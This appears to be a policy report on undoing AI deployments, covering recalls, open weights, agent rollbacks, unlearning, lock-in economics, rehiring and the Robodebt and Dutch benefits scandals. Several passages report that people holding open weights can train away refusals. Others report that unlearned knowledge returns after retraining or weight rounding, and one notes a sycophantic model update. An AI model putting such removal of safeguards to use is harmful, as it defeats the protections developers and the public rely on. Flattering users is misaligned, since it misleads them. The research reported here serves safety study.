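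Waymo carried out these recalls by restricting its cars, not by sending them back to a factory. It owns all the vehicles, so it did not have to find or persuade any other owner. It could also keep running them on city streets, which made the withdrawal much easier to bear than losing the whole service would have been.

Stopping freeway driving took a day. Making it safe enough to resume took weeks, and the fix then turned out not to work. A separate federal inquiry concerns Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, mostly after the company had installed an update meant to prevent this. A software fix is in effect a new deployment, so it can fail too.

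### Copies that nobody can call back

A developer has less control over published weights than Waymo has over its cars. A model has open weights if anyone may download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can remove the files from its website, but it cannot delete the copies other people have already made or make those people install a corrected version.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2, then took it down because they had missed a required test for toxic output. The news site 404 Media reported that other people had already downloaded the model and put it back online, so the withdrawal, though easy, achieved almost nothing.

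If a developer shares model weights with three known laboratories, it could in principle ask each one to delete its copy and check that it had done so. That release would be reversible, or at worst practically irreversible. Once thousands of strangers have the files, nobody knows who holds them and no available action would establish that the last copy was gone, so the release is strictly irreversible for the purposes of this report.

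People who hold copies can also change them. Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train a model further until it stops refusing. A developer that hosts a model can add filters and monitor how people use it, but these protections don't cover copies that other people run themselves.

However, the same permanence protects users. If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-4o, people who preferred it could have kept it without the company's permission. A health service with its own copy of a scan-reading model could keep using it if the supplier tripled the price or went bankrupt, and could return to last year's version whenever it wanted.

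### Undoing what an agent has done

An AI agent can book appointments, send messages or change records. Switching it off stops further actions but does not undo earlier ones. Database researchers faced a similar problem decades ago, when they had to decide what should happen if a long series of changes failed partway through.

A database normally treats a group of changes as a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. To guarantee this, it can lock the records involved until the transaction ends, and restore their old values if something goes wrong. This works well for a transaction that takes a fraction of a second, but one that lasts for hours would hold up everyone else who needs those records.

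Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of shorter ones, which they called a saga. Each step takes effect at once, and other people's transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either all the steps succeed or it runs compensating transactions to amend what the saga has already done. If a saga fails at its fourth step, for example, the full sequence is

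*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

where *T*₁ to *T*₃ are the completed steps and each *C* offsets the *T* with the same number, starting with the latest.

A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets one earlier action and leaves everybody else's work alone. Restoring a saved state, by contrast, returns every record to its condition at one moment and erases everything done since.

Suppose an agent at one of the health service's hospitals wrongly moves 300 appointments overnight. If staff notice before the clinics open, they can restore the calendar from the previous evening's copy and lose nothing. If they notice only at noon, after receptionists have booked 40 more patients, restoring the copy would delete those bookings. The hospital would then do better to move the 300 appointments back one at a time and find new times for patients whose old slots have been taken.

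Some of these corrections in effect reverse the mistake completely, because the patient never knew about it. Others are closer to compensation. A patient who took a day off work for an appointment that had vanished might get an apology and an earlier slot the following week, but will not get the day back.

Now suppose the agent also emails one patient's cancer diagnosis to another patient. Restoring the hospital's records would not affect the email, and a second email asking the recipient to delete the first would not make them forget the diagnosis. The hospital can apologise or pay damages, but it cannot make the information private again.

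The order of an agent's steps therefore matters. If the hospital lets the agent prepare all its changes but holds back the emails until someone has checked them, it can still cancel the earlier steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues advise requiring approval before an irreversible decision, which here means before the emails are sent. Only a few of the agent's actions would need such approval, but it is hard to know which ones, since moving an appointment can be harmless for one patient and delay urgent treatment for another.

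### Taking something out of a trained model

A developer might want to keep a model and remove only one thing from it, such as a bad habit or dangerous knowledge. This is difficult because each weight contributes to many of the model's behaviours and facts, and further training adjusts many weights together. Training that taught the model one habit may also have altered others, and the new weights contain no record of their earlier values.

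OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, but the company suspected that together they had caused the model's sycophancy. It rolled back to the previous model rather than trying to remove the sycophancy from the new one, so it also lost the update's improvements.

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, compared two ways of changing a model's behaviour. One alters the original weights directly. The other freezes them and puts the new behaviour in a small additional module, which a developer can later remove. Konduru measured how much of the original behaviour came back with a recoverability factor:

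RF = 1 − *D*(original, recovered) / *D*(original, adapted)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. The factor is 1 if the recovery attempt restores the original behaviour exactly and 0 if it has no effect.

The main tests used two small language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. After Konduru removed the module completely, the divergence from the original was less than one millionth, so the factor was 1. Direct changes left some divergence at every strength tested. The weakest change left 0.169 in the smaller model and 0.355 in the larger one, and the strongest left about 15 in both.

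The exact recovery is expected, because removing a separate part from a model whose other weights never changed must restore the original. Konduru assumed that nobody had saved a copy of the directly changed models' original weights. With a copy, their recovery would have been just as exact. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. One table gives the recoverability of directly changed models as 0 and another as between 10% and 40%, and one reported distance is larger than the maximum possible under the paper's own definition. Even so, a developer who wants to be able to undo a change should save the old weights or keep the change separate from them.

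Neither precaution helps if the unwanted material was in the original training data, because then every earlier version contains it too. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove it afterwards. The result is usually compared with a model that was never trained on the data. Training a new model without the data would meet that standard exactly, but may take as much computation as the first training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation by dividing the data among several smaller models whose outputs are combined, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them.

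For large language models, developers mostly use methods that adjust the finished weights, which takes less computation than retraining them from scratch. These methods often hide knowledge without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used such methods to try to remove a set of facts from models. They then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the retraining data. Accuracy on the other facts returned to 88% of its original level, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

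A model can recover unlearned knowledge without new training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded models' weights to fewer digits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before rounding and 83% after. One explanation is that unlearning changed the weights so little that rounding erased many of the changes.

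Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better than adding safeguards afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts related to biological threats before training. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far more than models given safeguards after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in a question.

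How much imperfect unlearning matters depends on who has the weights. The developer of a hosted model can add filters and prevent users from retraining it. Anyone with a copy of an open model can retrain it to recover information that unlearning was meant to remove, as Deeb and Roger did.

### Legal duties to withdraw, recall and delete

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing a system and recalling it. Withdrawal stops a system still in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that users already have. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

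The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied this duty from 2 August 2026 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would normally include scan-reading software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

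For general-purpose models, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. They suit hosted models well, but the developer of an open model could not retrieve copies already downloaded, even if it were fined and stopped offering the model for download.

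US agencies have used older laws. California acted against Waymo by changing the terms of its permit, and the recalls came under federal vehicle safety law. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has gone further by ordering companies to destroy models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built with its users' photos. In 2022 it made the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, destroy algorithms derived from illegally collected data.

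A third order removed a facial recognition system but could not undo the humiliation of customers it had wrongly identified. In 2023 the Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that misidentified customers as shoplifters, and that staff had then followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

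Anthropic has committed to keeping old weights so that it can reverse a retirement, whereas the Commission orders deletion to make a model's removal final, because the company under order should never have had the model. Any saved copy that lets a developer restore a model also leaves its removal incomplete. A law requiring developers to keep every old version would need an exception for models that nobody should be able to restore.

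### What each view needs from physical reversal

Under the Undo requirement, publishing a model's weights is a loss of control even if the developer tested the model carefully and nobody ever misuses it. The misdirected diagnosis is a smaller loss of the same kind. Developers who accepted this requirement would host their models, save old versions, keep later changes in removable modules and require approval before an agent did anything permanent.

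Hosting a model gives the power to undo to the developer. A hospital that relies on a hosted model cannot stop the developer from retiring it, and cannot restore last year's version if the developer has deleted it. If the weights are open, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, but the hospital can keep a copy of an earlier version and return to it. As Chin and colleagues point out, a claim about control has to specify who is in control, and the same release can meet or fail the Undo requirement depending on who that is.

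It also seems too strict to treat every unrecallable copy alike. A small open model that sorts photographs is as impossible to recall as one that could help someone make a weapon. A defender of the Undo requirement can say that releasing the photo-sorting model gives up control over something unimportant. But then the seriousness of the loss depends on what people can do with the copies, which is what the Future-choice requirement is about.

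On that view, a release is compatible with human control if defences and later decisions still work despite the copies. Suppose an open model is good at finding security flaws in hospital software. Hospitals keep control of their systems if they can use the model to find and repair the flaws before criminals exploit them, but not if repairs take months and attacks take hours, even though they are still free to choose a different security policy.

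After an open model is released, people may be able to control some of its uses but not others. A government that banned the use of the model to score job applicants could enforce the ban against most large employers, even though the files remained on thousands of computers. A ban on using the model for fraud would do little to stop an anonymous group.

The answer can also change over time, because people may find ways to make an old model more capable or combine it with tools that did not exist when its developer published it. Defences that once worked may also become inadequate. Supporters of the Future-choice requirement can accept that some copies cannot be recalled, but they require a margin of safety before release, because the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards if the risks turn out to be greater than expected.

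## Economic reversal: working again without the AI system

Rebuilding the regional health service's radiology department would cost 40 million euros, while the software that replaced it cost 4 million. That difference built up over five years through a series of decisions, most of them sensible at the time.

### How the way back becomes expensive

In the first few months, the service could have gone back to its old method almost for free, because the radiologists were still on the payroll and the viewing stations were in a storeroom. The service could not recover the money it had spent on installing the software. In principle, such sunk costs should not affect later decisions. They still favor keeping the software, because that now costs only the yearly fee, while every step back to the old method takes new money.

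Next, the hospitals reorganised their work around the software. Because it reads a scan in minutes, they began booking the scan and the consultation for the same morning, and doctors ordered 50% more scans. The old department could not have handled that many, so working without the software again would now require a larger department or fewer scans.

Then the people and firms that had supported the old method left. Some radiologists retired and others found jobs elsewhere. The agency that supplied temporary staff closed its local office, the maker of the viewing stations stopped repairing them, and the medical school cut its training places. The health service had no say in most of this and could not reverse it by changing its own policy.

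Meanwhile, other providers adopted similar software. If a private clinic can read a scan for 8 euros and the service has to pay radiologists 25, the service will lose money or patients if it alone goes back to using radiologists. It might manage well enough if every provider went back together, but none gains by going first. A government could remove this obstacle by applying the same rule to every provider, at least if they are all in the same country, though the rule would not bring back the radiologists.

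### How early choices decide which method survives

The economist Brian Arthur modelled part of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns if each new user makes it more valuable to the next. Scan-reading software may improve as more hospitals report its errors to the supplier. Radiology departments also benefit when there are more of them, because they can share trainees and temporary staff.

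Suppose a country's hospitals choose between software and radiologists one at a time, in random order. For half of the hospitals, software is worth 10 and radiologists 7, and for the other half, software is worth 6 and radiologists 12. Each time a hospital chooses a method, that method's value rises by 1 for every hospital that chooses later.

At first, every hospital picks the method that suits it. But once software is seven hospitals ahead, even a hospital better suited to radiologists will choose software, because 6 + 7 is more than 12. From then on, the lead can only grow. Radiologists win permanently in the same way if they get four hospitals ahead.

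Radiologists are the better method for this country overall, with an average starting value of 9.5 compared with 8 for software. But software still wins about 36% of the time, only because enough of the hospitals it suits happen to choose early. Once 40 hospitals use software and 10 use radiologists, a hospital better suited to radiologists would get 46 from software and only 22 from radiologists. Somebody would have to pay that hospital more than 24 to choose radiologists.

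The result depends on returns that keep growing. If the fiftieth hospital adds much less benefit than the fifth, both methods can survive. Users in Arthur's model choose only once, so the model is better at explaining how a method comes to dominate than why its users stay with it.

### Keeping a technology that nobody would now adopt

Avinash Dixit addressed that second problem in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). In his model, a firm pays a sunk cost to start an activity whose value rises and falls unpredictably. It can stop at any time, but it must pay the starting cost again to return.

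Suppose an AI system costs 4 to adopt and 1 a year to run. The interest rate is 2.5%, and the system's yearly value typically changes by about 10% a year. A user who assumed that the value would never change would adopt the system if it was worth more than 1.1 a year, enough to cover the running cost and the interest on 4. The same user would abandon it if it was worth less than 1. Dixit's equations put the two points much further apart:

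| Situation | Adopt above | Abandon below |
|---|---|---|
| Value never changes, leaving is free | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Value changes, leaving is free | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Value changes, leaving costs 4 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Between the two points, people who have the system keep it and people who don't have it don't adopt it. For example, a user would keep a system that brings in 0.9 a year, even though running it costs more than that, because leaving would save only 0.1 a year and returning would cost 4 if the value recovered. If leaving also costs money, users keep the system longer, and others are slower to adopt it because waiting has a value of its own. The health service would pay ten times as much to leave as it paid to adopt, so its two points would be much further apart.

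Staying is the best option Dixit's users have, which makes it hard to judge control from behaviour. If a hospital keeps its software for ten years, its managers may like it, or they may wish they had never bought it and still be right to keep it.

### When ChatGPT disappeared from Italy

Researchers can observe some of these costs directly when a tool disappears without warning. Italy blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from the end of March 2023 until 28 April. The episode is mostly of historical interest because the chatbot was only a few months old, but the ban covered a whole country.

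Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italian users with those in Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before and after Italy's ChatGPT ban. Overall output did not change significantly, although the Italians resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. One explanation is that they had been losing time on ChatGPT's faulty answers. Searches for software that disguises a user's location jumped after the ban, so some users probably never lost access to ChatGPT. GitHub's own AI coding assistant also kept working.

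*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT until four weeks after it. The Italian users' output fell by 6.4% during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. The drop was largest among less experienced programmers.

Both studies found a small average loss, but they disagree about novices, so the effect on that group remains unsettled. Bonabi and colleagues' longer study period does not fully explain the disagreement, because they found the largest overall fall, about 8%, in the first week, which Kreitmeir and Raschky also covered. The difference in measures does not seem to fully explain it either. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much, but Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar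 results when they counted amounts too.

The ban also put Italians at a disadvantage against competitors it did not cover. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts of the same companies. A country that gave up AI for longer would face this problem in every industry that competes abroad.

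### Outages and workers who kept their gains

Outages are shorter than bans, but they happen far more often. At Singapore Management University, Cheng Qiang and two colleagues studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during these outages, according to the university.

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compares records of 5,868 outages at AI companies and related services, from January 2025 to October 2026, with activity on Ethereum, a public ledger on which automated programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage at the AI developers Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by a third. It was down by about as much two days later and then appeared to rebound, leaving a shortfall of about 15% over four days. Programs already in use kept trading as usual.

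These traders used AI to build their software, but the software did not need AI to run. A health service that used AI only to write its booking program could lose the AI for a day without any patient noticing. But if it used AI to read every scan, losing the AI would stop the readings.

Some workers also keep part of their gains from a tool when it stops working. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. During outages lasting a few minutes to a few hours, agents who had been using it still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they had it.

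The agents seem to have learned from using the assistant. Those who had used it for only a month were not much faster during outages, but those who had used it for three months were. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start benefited during outages, while those who had often ignored them did not. The estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and customers who wrote in during an outage may have had simpler problems.

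The agents had also kept answering customers themselves while using the assistant. A radiologist who no longer reads most scans gets much less practice, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if humans went back to reading scans after five years.

### Who is willing to work without AI

Experiments with volunteers probably understate how much people depend on AI. In August 2025, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began a new experiment to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Participants had to do some of their work without AI, and significantly more programmers refused to take part for that reason. METR concluded that the results probably underestimated the benefit of AI.

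Even people who agree to stop using AI can find it difficult. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to go without language models for four working days. They put off some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower standards in their writing. They often misjudged how long work would take because they had not noticed how much AI had sped it up. They also felt they had to use AI to keep up with everyone else. One student would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week.

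A larger experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), had 625 participants, all ChatGPT users willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, so it excluded people who would have needed 400 dollars. The Italian ban avoided this problem because it did not rely on volunteers, but few people had built their work around ChatGPT by then.

### Firms that brought people back

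Employers have reversed some decisions to replace people with AI. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice system. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* reports that the bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime. On 21 August the bank admitted that it had not considered everything relevant and reversed the cuts, while the staff and the rest of the operation were still in place.

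Klarna, a Swedish payments company, only partly reversed its heavy reliance on AI chatbots for customer service. It began recruiting people again in 2025. According to *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026), its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone too far. Klarna described the new staff as a "small number" of highly skilled people for complex and sensitive cases.

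The carmaker Ford also combined the two methods. Over three years, it hired, promoted or rehired 350 experienced engineers to fix quality problems that its automated tools had failed to solve and to teach younger colleagues. Neither company restored its old way of working, but by a functional standard such as Verbruggen's, they may have recovered what they needed.

It is hard to establish how common such reversals are. SHL, a company that sells staff assessments, surveyed more than 1,000 American workers in mid-2026. Hong reports that 19.1% said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. That share of the whole American workforce would be about 30 million people. Yet employers cited AI in only about 176,000 announced job cuts in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks them. Announced cuts leave out many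 dismissals, but surely not 99% of them, so many respondents must have understood the question more loosely.

A figure from the recruitment company Robert Half is more believable, because it comes only from managers who had eliminated positions after adopting AI. About three in ten had since added positions back, though not necessarily by rehiring the same people. Jacobs reports in *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* that about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to their old employer, based on the employment records of 2.4 million workers at 142 companies. These records cover layoffs for any reason, so they don't show the rate for layoffs caused by AI.

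Most dismissed workers would at least consider returning. In SHL's survey, only 6.6% of the Americans ruled it out, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*. But about half of those who might return wanted substantially more pay, and many wanted written guarantees of job security. An employer who dismisses people by mistake can therefore usually reverse the dismissals, but at a higher cost.

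### The people nobody hired

Employers cannot rehire people who never entered the profession. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) warns that the recovery in hiring may leave out entry-level workers. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people whom employers never hired, not to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

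A dismissed radiologist still knows how to read scans, and the hospital may have their address. Someone who chose another career ten years earlier has neither the skill nor any connection to the hospital. To make up for that missing radiologist, the region has to find a new recruit, pay for years of training and employ enough experienced radiologists to teach.

The shortage also appears late. Suppose a region has 40 radiologists, two of whom retire each year, and admits two trainees a year to a five-year programme. It then stops admitting trainees for five years. Earlier trainees continue to qualify during those years, so the region still has 40 radiologists and nothing seems wrong. In the next five years nobody qualifies, and the number falls to 30, even if the region reopens the programme at the start of the sixth year. People would have noticed a layoff of ten radiologists at once, and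 the region could have reversed it within months.

Some employers have seen the danger. IBTimes UK reports that IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, warned that without new recruits "there's no pipeline" in three to five years.

Call centres would be easier to rebuild. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, so many could presumably be tempted back. Training new agents would take longer without the AI, but still less than a year. In the company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, agents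 without AI needed eight to ten months to reach a speed that agents with AI reached in two months.

### How much of the gap AI explains

The 1.5 million missing jobs are the difference between actual employment and an extended trend, so the figure depends on a baseline that nobody could observe. White-collar hiring might have slowed even without AI. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations started to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made beginners less useful because they learn more slowly away from colleagues.

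Evidence from Denmark also suggests caution. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment records and ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or working hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, although most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted chatbots. The financial data company S&P Global likewise concludes that other causes were often at least as important as AI in recent job cuts. But the Danish figures end around late 2024, when AI systems could do far less than they can now, so they are weak evidence about 2026. For call centres, Revelio Labs found that the decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, which does not prove that chatbots caused it.

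A drop in training can make it harder to go back to working without AI, whether or not AI caused the drop. If high interest rates stopped firms from training accountants in 2023, they will still be short of experienced ones in 2033, when they may want to check or replace an AI system. The cause does affect whether the shortage ends without help. Hiring can recover when interest rates fall, but if AI now does the work that beginners used to learn from, lower rates will not give employers a reason to hire them.

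### Keeping a fallback or changing suppliers

The Undo requirement calls for a working fallback, meaning that people could return to the earlier method and do the job acceptably. A written plan is not enough. The health service would need radiologists who regularly read scans without AI, usable equipment, and a way to expand the team.

In about 14% of all hours in Wu's records, at least one of 17 major AI developers had a disruption that affected programmers, so a service that relies on AI is likely to be interrupted at times. A small team of ten radiologists would be enough for outages, because they could read the urgent scans and leave the rest until the next day.

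Ten radiologists could not replace the software permanently, but they would make it possible to return to working without it. If each radiologist could train one person every five years, and nobody left, the service would have 20 radiologists after five years and 40 after ten. At 200,000 euros a year each, the original ten would cost 2 million a year. After 20 years, the service would have spent 40 million on them, as much as rebuilding the department would cost. But they would also have read scans and might have caught some of the software's mistakes, so the money would have paid for more than the ability to return.

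Under the Future-choice requirement, the service can depend on AI as long as it can change its supplier, its contract terms and what it uses the software for. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that delegation need not disempower people who still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

The health service's ability to change terms depends on having an alternative, so a fallback can protect its bargaining position even if nobody ever uses it. The service could switch to a rival system for 3 million euros, so its present supplier can charge up to about 3 million more than the rival, in total, before leaving becomes cheaper. If the rival went out of business, the next alternative would be the neighbouring region's radiologists, at 5 million. If that region had adopted the same software, the only alternative would be a new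 department, at 40 million, and the supplier could raise its price accordingly.

The number of suppliers can also be misleading, because two scan-reading suppliers that rent computers from the same company, or build on the same underlying model, could fail on the same day. Most of the outage reports Wu collected gave no cause, but of the disruptions to AI developers' services with a stated cause, 27% began at a cloud company whose computers the developer used.

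Suppose, though, that five independent suppliers compete, contracts are short, and the region can switch systems in a week, but nobody there can read a scan without AI. The region then fails the Undo requirement, but supporters of the Future-choice requirement would compare it to a town that can choose among electricity companies but could not live without electricity. Their comparison works if at least one supplier is good enough. If all five systems missed the same kind of tumour, switching would not help the patients, and the region would need people who could read those scans until a supplier corrected the fault.

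## Institutional reversal: taking back authority and repairing wrongs

A health service's own rules may still hold it back even if it has kept some radiologists and can choose among suppliers. The regional health service's board needs only one vote to repeal the rule that makes doctors justify in writing any disagreement with the AI system. Giving doctors back the authority to decide takes longer, because the hospitals need staff who can use it and managers who will let them. The board also has to decide what to do for patients harmed by the old rule, such as a woman whose doctor suspected a tumour but did not overrule the system's reading.

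A government can repeal a rule without recovering the authority to act differently, and can do both without repairing any of the harm.

### What keeps an arrangement in place

In most legal systems a later law overrides an earlier one, so repeal usually needs only a majority. Entrenched rules can't be repealed this way. Andrae cites the philosopher Peter Suber's distinction between clauses that protect other rules from amendment and clauses that protect themselves. Most German lawyers hold that their constitution's ban on amending some of its principles must also protect itself, since otherwise a two-thirds majority could delete the ban first and the principles afterwards. Treaties are a different obstacle, because a state that cancels one cannot revive it unless the other parties agree again.

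People who gain from an arrangement may block a change to it even where the law allows one. Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) argues that the self-reinforcing process Brian Arthur found in markets is often stronger in politics. People plan their lives around a policy, and those in power can use it to change the rules in their own favour. A policy's failure is also harder to detect than a product's, and competition does not remove a bad policy. The supplier of scan-reading software and the managers who have already spent the savings might defend it, while the patients it fails are scattered and many never learn of its errors.

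Long contracts bind people who never signed them. In 2008 Chicago leased its parking meters to a private company for 75 years for about $1.15 billion. The city can still close a street, but it must compensate the company for lost income. A health service that had agreed to let an AI supplier read all its scans for ten years would be in a similar position if it wanted doctors to read some of them.

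Administrative knowledge can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. When software takes over a kind of decision, the officials who used to make it move to other work and their instructions go out of date. The software can then become a reason not to change the policy. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives the example of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Its method of counting earnings made some people's payments vary sharply, but the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

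### How Australia tried to undo Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of receiving too much in benefits. Centrelink, which pays benefits, got a person's annual income figure from the tax office, divided it evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, lost the job, and spent the second half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before.

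Robodebt did not use AI, as Lazarus (2023) points out in *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) calls the algorithm comparatively simple and its harms entirely predictable. Carney thinks even calling the scheme automated decision-making is a stretch, because the agency was already matching the same data before it began. The main change was that officials stopped investigating mismatches before the agency raised a debt. The agency could then raise 20,000 debts a week, as many as officials had previously calculated in a year.

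According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the pilot began in April 2015 and the scheme was under heavy criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, about four and a half years after the pilot began. The law had never allowed the method, so Parliament did not have to repeal anything. But the checks that should have exposed this mostly failed. Carney calculates that only one debt in 2,000 reached an outside tribunal. When the agency lost there, it avoided appealing, which kept the rulings from becoming widely known.

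Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) reports the lower figures used in court: A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people. Of those people, 381,000 had paid a total of A$751 million.

Returning that money was the easiest part of the repair because the government cancelled all the debts based on averaging, so officials did not have to recalculate each one. Class action members also received about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that their lawyers had not seen, and some members went back to court. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. That brings the total redress to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent.

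Most of this total is cancelled or refunded debt, and compensation for each person is modest. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed fixed payments of A$350 to A$1,750. People who want an individual assessment can claim more, including up to A$50,000 for an injury or illness that the debt contributed to. Those payments will begin only in mid-2028, 13 years after the pilot.

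The settlement also covers people who became ill after a false debt contributed to someone's death. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes evidence from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The settlement can offer only compensation for such losses.

Poor records made it harder to find out what had happened. The agency had not marked which cases came from Robodebt, so staff had to search the tribunal files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings. They could not search the agency's internal reviews this way, and nobody knows how many people asked it to reconsider a debt and were refused.

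### Whether officials got their authority back

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Many of the commission's 57 recommendations aimed to rebuild what automation had displaced or ignored. They included more face-to-face service, more social workers, better ways for front-line staff to raise concerns, and possibly an internal college to train them. The commission also wanted clear routes for people to challenge automated decisions and a body to audit the systems.

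Some of this has happened. A new tribunal can refer a fault that affects many people to the department responsible, which then has three months to report what it has done in response. Carney considers this a real improvement but doubts it is enough, because so few wrong decisions reach a tribunal.

Meanwhile the government has automated other decisions. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, wrote in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* (2026) that a program now calculates support packages for older people. A human assesses each person and enters the data, but cannot change the result. Anyone who appeals can get only a new assessment, which goes back into the program. Chaney was promoting a legal framework that would let officials override such results, and noted that most of these programs are much simpler than AI. In July 2026 the government announced plans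 for its own rules, but Carney found too little detail in them to be optimistic. Australia ended Robodebt and refunded the debts without establishing a general rule that a human can overturn an automated decision.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance that depends on their income and costs. From 2005 the tax authority interpreted the law so strictly that parents who could not document part of their costs might have to repay a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials labelled many of them fraudsters, which could disqualify them from a payment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted the strict interpretation until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

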